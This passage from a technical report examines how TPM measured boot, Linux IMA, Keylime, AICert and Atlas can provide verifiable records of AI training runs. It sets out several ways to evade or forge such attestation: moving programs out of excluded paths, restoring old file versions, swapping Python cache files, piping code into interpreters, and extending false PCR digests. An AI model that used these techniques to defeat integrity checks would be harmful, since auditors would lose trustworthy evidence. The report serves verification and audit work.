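NICo repeats the check when a tenant returns the server to the pool. Google similarly applies a boot policy across its own fleet.

For a training record, the main limitation is that NICo checks the scout image, while the training runs on a different operating system that the tenant starts later. A pass is evidence about the server's firmware before the handover, but to support a claim about the run, the developer needs a new quote taken after the server has booted the training image.

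The approved values are also weak evidence for an outsider. NICo treats a new machine as uncompromised and adopts its first measurements as the standard, an approach NVIDIA calls trust on first use. An administrator can also have NICo approve every machine automatically. NVIDIA's sample command for this selects PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6, and NVIDIA warns that it enforces no particular values. On the Dell machine, two of those registers held only the separator, and none of the four identified the kernel. The check also omits firmware outside UEFI. It does not cover data processing units (DPUs), the network cards with their own processors that NICo uses to isolate tenants, because they have no TPM.

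### The TPM in an NVLink switch tray

NVIDIA added support for Lenovo's GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system, in version 2.1 of NICo. The system's GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches, which sit in separate trays. Each tray has a small computer and a discrete TPM. A complete record of the rack's boot state should include the switch trays, because gradients pass through the switches between GPUs.

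According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), a tray's quote reports PCRs 0 to 7, but NVIDIA supplies reference values only for PCR 0 (the firmware) and PCR 7 (the Secure Boot policy). This is more than most server manufacturers publish. With these values, a verifier can confirm that the firmware is NVIDIA's and that Secure Boot is on with the expected keys. For PCR 4, which covers Shim, GRUB and the kernel, the verifier has to find its own reference value or rely on Secure Boot having refused unsigned versions. On NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, both the firmware and Shim write to PCR 7, and NVIDIA's *TPM* notes that their entries include the certificates used to verify each component.

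The registers describe the software on the tray's own computer. They do not show whether the switch chips passed on the gradients unaltered.

### Managing 1,000 hosts

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers of one model. Of these, 600 run the newest firmware, 300 the version before it and 100 an older one. The network cards have two versions of their option ROM, a new UKI is halfway through its rollout, and some servers have not yet received the latest list of revoked Secure Boot keys. Each of these differences affects different registers:

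- Firmware affects PCR 0, with 3 possible values.
- The option ROM affects PCR 2, with 2 possible values.
- The UKI affects PCRs 4 and 11 together, with 2 possible pairs.
- The revocation list affects PCR 7, with 2 possible values.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 valid sets of values for these five registers. Adding a fourth firmware version raises the number to 32 until the administrators retire the oldest one. A policy that checks each log entry separately needs only nine approved items, or ten during the update.

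PCR 1 can make the number far larger. The Trusted Computing Group forbids firmware from measuring serial numbers into it, so that identical machines can share a value, but the UAPI Group reports that PCR 1 typically contains serial and model numbers. Systemd's stub also measures system tables into PCR 1, and these can include a machine's serial number. All 1,000 servers might have different values. The verifier can either ignore PCR 1 and lose the record of boot order and microcode, or check the PCR 1 log entries one by one.

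Maintenance affects the registers as follows:

| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Firmware update | Changes PCR 0, and sometimes PCR 1 or 4 |
| New processor or memory | Changes PCR 1 |
| Card moved to another slot | May change PCR 2, because the drivers may load in a different order |
| New UKI | Changes PCRs 4 and 11 |
| New disk partitions | Changes PCR 5 |
| New Secure Boot keys or revocation list | Changes PCR 7 |
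| New mainboard | Brings a different TPM, so the verifier must enrol the server again |
| GPU replaced with the same model | May change nothing |

The last row matters most for a training record. Firmware normally records a device's type but not its serial number, so the registers cannot show that the same eight GPUs stayed in a server throughout a run. The developer would need evidence from the GPUs themselves.

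NVIDIA advises administrators to study past reports and monitor the registers that stay stable, which reduces false alarms. PCRs 4 and 11 change with every new system image, but a training record must include them because they identify the software that ran.

### How quickly a passed check ages

When the log replays correctly and the verifier approves every entry, the quote supports claim 2, that an identified machine started an approved boot stack. If the training code is part of a dm-verity image, the quote also shows that the approved code was available on that machine, but it doesn't show that a job used it.

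This evidence describes the system at boot. Firmware normally writes PCRs 0 to 7 before the operating system takes over, so a quote taken on day 20 of a run repeats the values from day 1, even if administrators have since changed the running system. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an administrator may also be able to update a card's firmware while the operating system is running, which leaves PCRs 2 and 3 out of date until the next boot.

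Servers also drop out of large runs and rejoin them. If each of the 1,000 servers restarts once every 100 days on average, a 30-day run will have about 300 restarts. Each restart begins a new boot record, and the verifier needs a new quote before the server rejoins the job. The developer could enforce this in much the same way as NICo, by withholding the credentials for the training network until the server passes.

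After boot, the kernel keeps checking the disk image as it reads new blocks, as long as the kernel itself remains unaltered. One of systemd's newer registers, "login", records each user's first login since boot. A verifier that requests it during the run can see that an administrator has logged in, but not what they did.

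## Measuring running code with Linux IMA and Keylime

The root hash of a read-only disk image identifies the files that were available to a server, but not which ones it used. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can provide some evidence of use by continuing to measure after boot, hashing files when programs run or open them. *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for runtime measurement on Arm processors, traces IMA to a 2004 design.

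### From an opened file to a log entry

An IMA policy is a list of rules. Whenever a program runs a file, maps it into memory or opens it, the kernel compares the access with these rules. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, a guide from a Linux distribution, lists the conditions a rule can use, such as the kind of access, the user, the file's owner, the type of file system and a security label. If a matching rule calls for a measurement, the kernel proceeds as follows:

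1. It checks whether it has already measured this file and whether any program has written to it since. If the file is unchanged, the kernel adds nothing to the log.
2. Otherwise, it reads the whole file and hashes it.
3. It adds a line to a log in kernel memory.
4. It hashes the line's contents and extends the result into PCR 10.
5. It lets the program continue.

Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* gives an example of a log, in which one line (with the hashes shortened here) reads:

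`10 3d14…625b ima-ng sha1:a212…dafa /usr/lib/systemd/systemd`

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 10 | The register that the kernel extended |
| Template hash | 3d14…625b | Hash of the line's contents |
| Template | ima-ng | Format of the line |
| File hash | sha1:a212…dafa | Hash function, and the hash of the file |
| Path | /usr/lib/systemd/systemd | Where the program found the file |

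The template hash covers both the file hash and the path, so editing a path in the log makes the replay fail. The labels in a firmware log aren't protected this way. Even so, a path doesn't reliably identify a file, because the same path can lead to different files in different containers.

The example uses SHA-1, but researchers have found ways to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An operator could use this to prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with matching hashes. A training record therefore needs SHA-256 for both the file hashes and the register bank.

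The first line of the log is named `boot_aggregate` instead of having a path. Its hash covers the values of PCRs 0 to 7 when IMA starts, and on newer kernels usually PCRs 8 and 9 as well. The verifier recomputes this hash from the boot PCRs in the same quote. If the result matches the logged hash, the file log belongs to the boot recorded in those PCRs. This link matters because the kernel produces the log, and the verifier relies on measured boot to trust the kernel, as Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains.

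PCR 10 has no single correct value because services start in parallel and open their files in a different order at each boot, so the verifier has to check the log line by line. The verifier also needs to know which IMA policy was active, because a short log may come from a server with little activity or from a policy with few rules. An administrator can load a policy while the system is running. IMA can measure a policy file as it loads it, but it is safer to include the policy in the approved boot image and build the kernel to reject later changes.

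### Recording files and blocking them

The IMA measurement mode described so far never stops a program. A separate mode, appraisal, compares each file with a stored reference and blocks access if they differ. The reference is a signature stored with the file for programs that should never change, and a hash for files that do change.

A hash gives weaker protection than a signature. According to the IMA documentation, the kernel checks the hash when a program reads the file and updates it after a program writes to the file. Hash appraisal can therefore detect edits made to the disk while the server is off, but not edits an administrator makes on the running server, because the kernel updates the hash to match. A signature allows both kinds of edit to be detected, unless the administrator has the signing key.

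Appraisal relates to measurement much as Secure Boot relates to measured boot, and it has the same limits as Secure Boot for an outside verifier. The two modes work well together, though, because the `ima-sig` log format adds each file's signature to its log entry. The verifier can then accept operating-system files based on who signed them and still require exact hashes for the training code.

### How Keylime checks a running server

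Keylime automatically collects and checks this evidence. It began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (*Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, 2024), and its founding paper, by Schear, Cable and colleagues, dates from December 2016 (Keylime, *Additional Reading*). Its four components are an agent that runs on each monitored server, a registrar that enrols the server's TPM, a verifier that checks the evidence, and a command-line tool, called the tenant, that administrators use to control the system (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, *PRA-TLS*, 2026).

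Once a server has enrolled, the verifier polls it repeatedly. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the request that opens each cycle:

1. The verifier asks the agent for a fresh quote, which the agent returns with the IMA log.
2. The verifier checks the quote and replays the log against PCR 10.
3. It looks up each line of the log in its runtime policy.
4. If every line passes, it waits and starts again.

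The sample output in Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* shows a failed quote only two seconds after the last successful check.

A runtime policy lists the accepted hashes for each path. It can list several for one path, so that both the old and the new version of a library pass during an update. It can also contain public keys, and the verifier then accepts files with valid signatures from those keys. Keylime includes a tool that generates policies from a root file system, package repositories or the log of a running machine. An outsider should avoid generating a policy from the log, for the same reason that it should not take boot reference values from the operator's own servers.

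Administrators can give the verifier an exclude list of paths to ignore. IMA still measures those files, so their hashes remain in the log and a stricter verifier could check them later. A `dont_measure` rule in the IMA policy is more damaging because the kernel records nothing about the files it matches. Red Hat's tool for generating policies leaves out several directories, including `/tmp`, `/mnt` and `/var`. Clusters often attach shared storage under `/mnt` and keep container images under `/var`, so an administrator has to add hashes for the training software there or leave it unchecked.

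In an example from Keylime's documentation, an administrator runs a script that is missing from the policy. The verifier reports 781 good entries and one file not found, marks the server as failed and stops polling it. It can also send out a revocation notice. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a system in which Keylime detected violations in under one second and could then isolate the server by revoking its network and disk-encryption keys. Because polling stops after a failed check, even a false alarm leaves a gap in a training record until somebody restarts the checks.

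Keylime normally checks a server's current state, but someone reading a training claim may want to check a run that ended a year ago. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes archiving the evidence for later audits. The archive must also preserve the policy in force at the time and the link between each TPM's endorsement key and attestation key. Red Hat suggests recording both in Rekor, a tamper-resistant ledger. If the registrar were compromised, every record that depends on a false enrolment would still be unreliable, but the ledger would help auditors find those records. The archive is useful to an outsider only if someone other than the operator helped write the policy.

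### What a PyTorch job leaves in the log

Keylime's sample IMA policy measures files that programs run or map as executable code, and kernel modules that root (the administrator account) loads. It skips in-memory file systems and overlayfs, the layered file system that most containers use. The kernel's built-in `tcb` policy also measures firmware files and, according to openEuler, every file that root reads.

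The table applies both policies to the job, assuming for `tcb` that the job runs as root.

| Item | Keylime's sample policy | `tcb` policy |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Measured | Measured |
| PyTorch's compiled libraries | Measured | Measured |
| Kernel modules of the GPU driver | Measured | Measured |
| Firmware files that the kernel loads for a device | Not measured | Measured |
| `train.py` | Not measured | Measured |
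| Imported Python modules | Not measured | Measured, as source or as a compiled cache |
| Configuration files | Not measured | Measured |
| Data shards | Not measured | Measured when opened |
| Programs and libraries in a container | Not measured | Measured, but the log does not name the container |
| GPU code compiled during the run | Not measured | Measured only if the job reads it from a file on disk |
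| Code typed on the command line or received over the network | Not measured | Not measured |

The most serious omission under the sample policy is the training script. The kernel runs torchrun directly and measures it, but torchrun starts each worker process by passing `train.py` to Python as an argument. The kernel treats Python as the program and the script as an ordinary file that Python reads. Two jobs with different training scripts can therefore produce identical logs if they use the same libraries.

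If IMA measures the files that root reads, the log includes Python files, but Python may read a compiled cache instead of the source. When Python imports a module, it saves a compiled version in a `.pyc` file. On later runs, it opens only this cache if the source file's size and date match those stored in it. Someone can therefore change the program without changing the source by replacing the cache and keeping the stored size and date. The log would contain the altered cache's hash, but a verifier needs the correct hash to recognize the change. The verifier can get that hash by compiling the source itself. Because the default cache format includes the source file's date, this requires the developer to build the caches reproducibly.

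Running the whole job as root only to trigger these rules is poor security practice. A better option is to put the training code and its configuration on their own small disk volume and write an IMA rule that selects that file system by its unique identifier and measures every read from it by any user. The dataset can then stay on another volume, outside the log. It needs a separate method of measurement because IMA hashes a whole file when a program opens it, even if the program needs only a few records, and because openEuler's kernel limits the log to 100,000 entries by default, which a dataset of a million small images would exceed.

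Containers need more attention than any other item in the table because so many training jobs run in them. With the overlayfs rule, the log covers the host software that manages containers but not the interpreter, PyTorch or anything else inside them. Without the rule, files from all containers on the server appear in one log. In *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2025) built a system, integrated with an existing attestation framework, that lets a tenant attest one container without seeing information about the others. *PDRIMA* lists earlier designs that split the log and the registers by container. This separation is less necessary in a cluster that gives each server to a single job.

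The sample policy also skips files whose security labels mark them as logs or temporary files. *Update to version 0.2.7+1*, by Planas Dominguez, describes how openSUSE's developers searched a long list of label types for those that cover the changing parts of a system, for use in their own policy. Such rules keep the log short, but they also let an administrator who can label a program as temporary keep it out of the log.

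### Code without a measured file

PyTorch ships most of its GPU code inside its compiled libraries, so the hashes of those libraries cover it. However, its `torch.compile` function generates new GPU code for the particular model during the run. The driver sends this code to the GPU, and the CPU never maps it as executable, so the sample policy does not measure it.

The compiler may also produce small libraries for the CPU. IMA does measure these when PyTorch loads them from an ordinary disk, and because their hashes are new, the Keylime verifier marks the server as failed. The easiest fix is to exclude the cache directory, but this also exempts any other program placed there. It is safer to compile the model in advance on a reference machine, include the results in the approved image and tell the job to use them.

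Other code leaves no file to hash. Python accepts a program as text on the command line, through a pipe or from a network connection, and a running script can assemble new code as a string and execute it. No IMA policy covers these cases. A checkpoint in Python's pickle format can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so a file that looks like data may be code. An approved training script can therefore run unapproved code if it loads pickled files or accepts code from its arguments, and the verifier has to read the script to check whether it does either.

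IMA can miss changes to files on a network file system. It detects a change when a program on the same server writes to the file. If another machine changes a script on shared storage, the server's kernel may treat the script as already measured and skip the new version. A malicious storage device can also return the approved contents while IMA computes the hash and different contents later. Copying the code to a local disk before the job starts avoids the first problem, and dm-verity on that disk addresses the second.

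### Files that IMA measures only once

In February 2025, after experiments with Keylime, a researcher at the University of Illinois reported two problems to the kernel's IMA developers (Wang 2025). One was how IMA treats scripts. The other was that IMA logs an unchanged file only on its first use, which gives an attacker two ways to avoid detection.

In the first attack, the attacker runs a program from a directory on Keylime's exclude list. IMA logs the program, but the verifier ignores the entry. The attacker then moves the program to another directory on the same file system and keeps running it. The kernel still treats it as the same file, so it adds no entry for the new location. Keylime's automatic check misses the program, but an auditor who ignores the exclude list could find its hash in the log.

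The second concerns updates. After a server runs version A of a program, updates it to version B at the same path and runs that, the log contains both. If an attacker then puts version A back there, running it adds no third entry. Mimi Zohar, who works on IMA, pointed out that an updated package is a new file and that IMA measures it on first access. Wang replied that in the group's tests IMA did not record the restored version, whether or not it was a new file.

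The kernel discards an entry if the log already has one with the same path and hash. The build option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` turns this off, which makes the log longer. Without this option, a verifier that has approved two versions of a library cannot tell from the log which one a training job was using in, for example, its third week.

Zohar wrote that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set period, but nobody had submitted patches, which she said she would welcome. She also pointed to a change accepted for Linux 6.14 that lets an interpreter check with the kernel before it executes a script. IMA can then measure the script, even if the user passed it as an argument. However, each interpreter has to add the check, and to cover a training program, Python would need to make it for every imported module as well as the main script.

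The Illinois group's paper is *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, by Ruffin, Wang and colleagues. The Discovery Accelerator Institute lists it among the papers of a June 2025 conference on dependable systems. According to Sasaki and colleagues' summary, the study found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA-based detection, and its experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates make uncompromised machines fail attestation.

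### Overhead and false alarms

The best direct test of IMA's overhead in these sources is several years old. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* compared compile times for the Linux kernel with and without IMA. IMA was set to measure every file that any user ran and every file that root read. The compilation ran as root, so IMA measured every file it read, and the slowdown was not noticeable. However, the graph has a logarithmic scale, which would make a difference of a few per cent hard to see.

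Red Hat warns that IMA may significantly affect performance because it measures so many files. openEuler attributes the slowdown to the TPM, which the kernel has to access over a slow connection for each new measurement. To reduce the slowdown, openEuler measures one list of approved hashes for a whole software package. Files that match the list then need no separate log entry, which divides the number of TPM operations by the average number of files per list. However, the log then shows only that a package was approved, not which of its files the server opened.

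For training, most of this overhead should fall at the start of a job, because the job then repeats the same computation for days or weeks and opens few new programs. One of Keylime's examples has 3,042 good log entries, which would take about 30 seconds per boot if the TPM needed 10 milliseconds for each. Quotes take longer than individual measurements. In an experiment by Sasaki and colleagues, setting up a connection with a TPM quote and other attestation steps took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, including about 171 milliseconds to generate a key, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary secure connection. The GPUs can keep working during a quote, so even frequent polling should hardly slow training.

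False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier that finds a new hash cannot distinguish a legitimate update from tampering. If an automatic update replaces one library on 1,000 servers before anyone changes the policy, all 1,000 fail. If a failure also cuts servers off from the network, the update stops the training run. After one such incident, an operator will be tempted to lengthen its exclude list.

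Ruffin and colleagues reduced the false alarms by generating policies dynamically as packages changed. The 2021 paper proposes an intermediate repository that supplies packages that monitoring systems can check, with digital signatures for the files that an update changes. Red Hat's recent packages already include file signatures that IMA can add to its log. The Keylime project warns that signatures, unlike hashes, cannot be used to detect that a file has been renamed or replaced with an older signed version. Signatures are therefore too weak for the training code, though they are suitable for system utilities.

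A training cluster can avoid much of this trouble by not updating during a run. If the system runs from a read-only image, the verifier can approve the hashes of a new image before the servers reboot into it. The files that still change are mostly the job's own, which the developer knows about before the job starts.

### How far the log supports claim 3

Claim 3 is that the machine loaded the approved training code. With Keylime's sample policy and no container, the IMA log supports this claim for the interpreter, PyTorch's compiled libraries and the GPU driver. It provides no evidence about the Python program, which sets the model's architecture, loss function and data order and is the part a verifier most wants to check.

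If a rule measures every read from the code volume, the log can also show that the server opened the approved scripts after its last boot. The log does not record when a file was accessed or which process accessed it, so a script that an engineer opened in a text editor leaves the same entry as one that Python executed. Polling narrows the time of the first access to the interval between two quotes. Rebooting each server before the job and running nothing else on it makes it more plausible that the job used the logged files.

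The log cannot prove that the server ran only approved code, because code can run without being loaded from a file. This matters less against an intruder, who often has to put a program on disk and may not know which directories the policy skips. A rogue insider with root access knows which directories are skipped, and can pass a few lines of Python directly to an approved interpreter. An operator can also design the training program so that unmeasured input determines its important behaviour while every hash in the log still matches. To check an operator, the verifier therefore has to approve the IMA policy and read the training code as well as compare hashes. It still has to assume that nobody alters the kernel or the job's memory after the measurements.

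## Recording job settings, data and checkpoints in the TPM

IMA's log does not record a file's role in a job, such as dataset or base model. A checkpoint that the job writes appears in the log only if a program later reads it and an IMA policy rule covers that read. A training job can supply this information itself, because the TPM accepts digests from any program that can send it commands.

### What a job adds to the register

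Suppose the measured disk image includes a small program, here called the recorder, that starts every training job. For a fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the recorder could work as follows:

1. It copies the training code, the configuration, the base model and the dataset to local storage and hashes each of them.
2. It writes the four hashes into a short file, the manifest, and extends the manifest's hash, d₁, into a PCR that the boot left at zero.
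3. It runs the job.
4. It hashes the finished checkpoint and extends that hash, d₂, into the same PCR.
5. It passes the verifier's nonce to the TPM and asks for a quote over the boot registers and the job's register.

The job's register ends with the value H(H(00…0 ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂). A verifier that holds the manifest and the checkpoint can hash them to get d₁ and d₂, repeat the two extend operations and compare the result with the quote. The quote's signature covers the boot registers and the job's register. If the job's register returns to zero only when the machine resets, the verifier also knows that both entries were made after the recorded boot.

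An extra quote between steps 2 and 3 commits the developer to a list of inputs before the job has produced anything.

### AICert

Mithril Security, a French start-up, built a system of this kind with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain that even an auditor with the computing power to repeat a run may not be able to check a developer's account that way, because the same code and data can produce different weights. They therefore propose recording each step as it happens.

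The system, AICert, fine-tunes models on virtual machines that the developer rents from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The default machine has an A100, a GPU without a confidential computing mode, so AICert had to work with the evidence that a TPM can give. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and its *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, a job goes through these steps:

1. A command-line tool creates a virtual machine from a fixed, publicly auditable disk image. The boot fills the lower registers.
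2. A server program on the machine hashes its own certificate into PCR 15.
3. The server downloads the base model and the other inputs that the developer's configuration names, and hashes them into PCR 14.
4. It builds a container with these inputs and runs Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program.
5. It hashes the outputs into PCR 8.
6. It requests a quote over all the registers, signed by a key that the cloud provider vouches for, and returns this to the developer as a certificate.

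The documentation says in one place that the inputs and the final weights go in the "last two PCRs", but elsewhere it gives the numbers as 14 and 8. On a conventional Linux server, Shim and GRUB already write to PCRs 14 and 8. AICert's image boots as a unified kernel image, which needs neither program, so both registers are free.

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the guide in the project's code repository, explains what the image fixes in advance. PCR 4 covers the kernel and the initial RAM disk. PCRs 12 and 13 must stay at zero, which rules out extra kernel options and system extensions. The Axolotl container has no outside network connection while it trains, which closes one of the gaps in IMA by preventing the job from fetching undeclared data or code.

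The host around the container is less isolated. Its firewall rules allow outgoing traffic to any address on the port used for domain-name lookups, and a program on the host could use that port to fetch other data. A change to the rules would appear in PCR 4 only if someone made it in the image before boot, although Mithril Security says that any change would appear there.

In the guide's sample reference values, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 all hold the value that results when firmware records only the separator. The sample therefore contains no measurement of an option ROM from a GPU or any other card.

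### What the user checks

A user who receives a model and its certificate runs `verify()`, which compares the boot registers with AICert's known values. PCRs 8, 14 and 15 differ from job to job, so AICert has no known values for them, and Mithril Security tells users to compare those hashes by hand. A user who runs only `verify()` learns that the approved image started on a machine with a genuine TPM, but not which dataset or model the job used.

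AICert's sample configuration identifies the base model and the dataset by SHA-1 values, and a developer that prepares its own dataset could exploit SHA-1's weakness. The reference values for the manual check also come from the developer, who runs the script that builds the disk image and writes out its measurements. An outside verifier should instead build the image from the public source code and calculate the values itself.

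The certificate in PCR 15 helps with the relay problem, in which a server running unapproved code passes a verifier's request to an approved one. The client checks the quote when it connects. If it also checks that the server's certificate matches the hash in PCR 15, an unapproved server can forward the quote but cannot complete the connection without the approved server's private key. The key is in ordinary memory, so this protection fails if someone copies the key.

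AICert also reports how much computing the job used. This figure comes from the trainer program in the Transformers software library, not from a counter in the GPU. Mithril Security considers it more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time, which gives only an upper bound. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the upper bound for a ten-hour job on one A100 is about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the real figure may be less than half of that. However, a verifier can calculate the upper bound from its own clock and the number of GPUs, without having to trust the trainer program's figure.

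### AICert's present status

The project is old for this field. Mithril Security created the repository in July 2023 and announced the project with the Future of Life Institute on 23 July 2024. When the software index Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in May 2025, its most recent change was from 25 June 2024, a month before the announcement. H Company, a French developer of AI agents, acquired Mithril Security in May 2025.

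Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* still warns readers not to use the software in production and lists support for several GPUs as "coming soon". Aguirre and Millet report that AICert works only for fine-tuning, only on Azure and only with public data, and that no third party has audited it. They planned to add support for Azure's confidential GPUs next. AICert is best regarded as an unfinished proof of concept, but it is useful because its documentation describes the whole process from boot to certificate.

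### "Irrefutable proof"

Mithril Security's documentation and the 2024 announcement both state that AICert's certificates contain "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from. The register entries alone cannot provide that proof, because anyone with root access can forge them. For example, someone could rent an ordinary Azure machine with a TPM, then extend PCR 14 with the hash of a respectable public dataset and PCR 8 with the hash of a model trained on something else. The TPM would accept both digests and sign a valid quote, even if neither file had ever been on the machine.

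AICert's check would detect this forgery only because PCR 4 would show a different disk image. The entries in PCRs 8 and 14 would look exactly like those from an unforged run.

A PCR entry with digest *d* proves that some software with access to the TPM sent it *d* after that register's last reset, between the earlier and later entries. It does not prove that a file with this hash existed on the machine, that the job read the file, or that the checkpoint resulted from it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes the claims in an attestation as things the device "believes to be true", which is more careful than Mithril Security's description.

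To get from the register entries to "this dataset produced this checkpoint", a verifier has to establish four further points:

- On the approved system, only the recorder can extend the job's register.
- The recorder sends a digest only after hashing the file, and it gives the job the same bytes that it hashed.
- The job trains on those inputs and no others, and the recorder hashes the job's real output.
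- Nobody altered the software or the data in memory during the run, and the GPU returned correct results.

The verifier can check the first three by reading the image's source code, since the boot registers show that the machine started that image. The quote contains no evidence about the last one. The evidence for causation therefore depends on reasoning about the software, which the TPM identifies.

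Mithril Security's own trust model requires the user to trust two parties, the cloud provider and AICert itself, although Aguirre and Millet write that hardware makes a trusted third party unnecessary. If the user can trust both, AICert provides useful evidence against a dishonest developer who rents the machine but does not control the cloud or the virtual TPM. On a developer's own servers, the same design would have no independent cloud provider.

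Claims about what a developer left out of training are the weakest. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet writes that developers can now prove they did not train a model on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data. AICert's sample job starts from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, and fine-tunes it on a small set of instructions. The certificate identifies the TinyLlama weights by their hash but does not record the data TinyLlama's developers used. It can show at most that the job used no fine-tuning files other than those listed. Someone still has to read those files because, as Mithril Security acknowledges, AICert does not inspect the data or the code.

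### Which register and which key

The choice of register affects what an administrator can hide. On PC-type TPMs, ordinary software can reset PCRs 16 and 23 at any time, so PCR 23 is a poor place for job entries even though it is meant for applications. An administrator could let the recorder extend correct digests, then reset the register and extend false ones. The verifier would not notice, because a quote contains only the current value and has no count of resets for individual registers.

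A register that resets only when the machine reboots also keeps a history of reported jobs. If a server runs jobs A, B and C without rebooting, the register combines all their entries. A developer who wants to show a verifier only job B must also hand over the digests for A and C, or the replay fails. The digests reveal that somebody reported other jobs, but not what those jobs contained. The developer can avoid revealing this by rebooting between jobs, which raises the reset counter, or by running a job without reporting it. AICert creates a new virtual machine for each job, which keeps the certificates simple but gives up this history.

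On servers that boot through Shim and GRUB, a job's entries in PCR 8 or 14 would come after the boot entries. The verifier can still use the event log to tell them apart, but it must replay both sets of entries.

A sealed signing key makes the evidence easier to check. The recorder signs the manifest and the checkpoint's hash with this key, and a reader needs only the public key and an auditor's confirmation of the boot state that the key requires. However, any program on the approved system that is allowed to use the key can have the TPM sign a false manifest. The developer could protect the key with a password held only by the recorder, but an administrator with access to the recorder's memory could read the password from it.

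Even with a good register and a sealed key, the verifier still relies on the recorder. These protections make it harder to lie from outside the approved system or to erase something the recorder has already reported.

### Hashing a large dataset

AICert handles one machine and a few files. A large pretraining run might use 65,536 data files, or shards, of 1 GB each. Extending the register with each shard's digest separately would be slow, and the register's final value would depend on the order in which the shards arrived.

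The recorder can instead combine the shards' hashes in a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that dm-verity uses. The tree combines hashes in pairs over 16 levels, and only its root has to go in the manifest. If 1,000 hosts share the work and each hashes 2 GB per second, hashing the shards takes about 33 seconds.

The tree also lets an auditor inspect part of a dataset that the developer will not publish. The developer supplies one shard and the 16 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root (512 bytes). The auditor recomputes the root and, if it matches the recorded one, knows that the shard belongs to the recorded dataset. If 1% of the shards contained benchmark questions that the auditor could recognise, a random sample of 300 shards would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

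### Hashing a trillion-parameter checkpoint

A checkpoint from which training can resume holds more than the weights. A common arrangement stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. For a model with a trillion parameters, the cost works out as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint size | 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB |
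| Share of each host, with 1,000 hosts | 14 GB |
| Time to hash that share at 2 GB/s | 7 seconds |
| Time for one host to hash the whole checkpoint | 7,000 seconds, almost two hours |
| Total for hourly checkpoints over 90 days | 2,160 × 7 seconds = 4.2 hours |

The last figure is 0.2% of the run if training stops during hashing. The GPUs can keep working if each host hashes its share of the checkpoint while copying it to storage. Hashing time is therefore not a serious objection to recording checkpoints.

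Every host has its own TPM, so the hosts need a shared record. Each host could hash its 14 GB share of the checkpoint, extend the hash into its job register and send it to a coordinator program. The coordinator combines the 1,000 hashes in a hash tree and sends every host the root, along with the ten neighbouring hashes that connect that host's share to the root. Each host checks that connection, extends the root into its TPM and requests a quote. The verifier then has 1,000 quotes that cover the same root, and each quote ties one share of the checkpoint to one machine's boot record.

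Developers usually publish only the model's weights, often in a different file format or at lower numerical precision, so the hash of the published files will not match any checkpoint in the record. The recorder therefore has to treat the conversion as another job, with the checkpoint as its input and the published files as its output.

### Restarts and failed hosts

A PCR links entries only until the next reboot, and a large run involves many reboots. The run needs a second chain outside the TPM. For checkpoint *t*, the record could be:

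r_t = H(r_(t−1) ‖ m_t ‖ s_t ‖ k_t)

Here m_t is the hash of a manifest that lists the settings and the participating hosts, s_t is the hash of the list of data the job used since the previous checkpoint, and k_t is the root of the checkpoint's tree. Each host extends r_t into its register. Changing an early record would change every later one, and the later quotes would no longer match.

Suppose the job saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and a host fails at step 10,600. A spare host boots, passes its own check and replaces it. All hosts then load the saved checkpoint and hash it again, which takes another seven seconds. The next record links back to the record for step 10,000 as its predecessor. If the loaded checkpoint has a different root hash from the saved one, someone changed the checkpoint in storage, perhaps by training it on undeclared data elsewhere.

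The record should also include the 600 lost steps. They did not affect the final model, but they used computing power, so a total without them would be too low. Engineers also go back to an earlier checkpoint on purpose when training becomes unstable, and the record has to include the steps they abandon.

When a host loses power, its TPM register values are lost, and any log entries made since its last quote are left without a signature. The verifier should therefore collect quotes at every checkpoint instead of waiting for the end of the run. With hourly checkpoints, a power failure on one machine leaves at most an hour of its log unsigned.

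### Linking the stages of development in Atlas

A training run is one stage in producing a model, along with collecting data, filtering it and fine-tuning. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that links records of these stages. A program running alongside each stage hashes every file that goes in or comes out. When the stage ends, the program signs a record of the hashes and the software environment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and training to the original data.

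Atlas keeps the records in a transparency log that extends Rekor. The log can also help date a TPM quote for anyone who checks it after the run, when it is too late to send a nonce. If the recorder uses the log's latest root hash as the nonce and then logs the quote, the quote must have been made after that root and before its own log entry.

The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas in every test. They call these results preliminary and leave training across several machines to future work.

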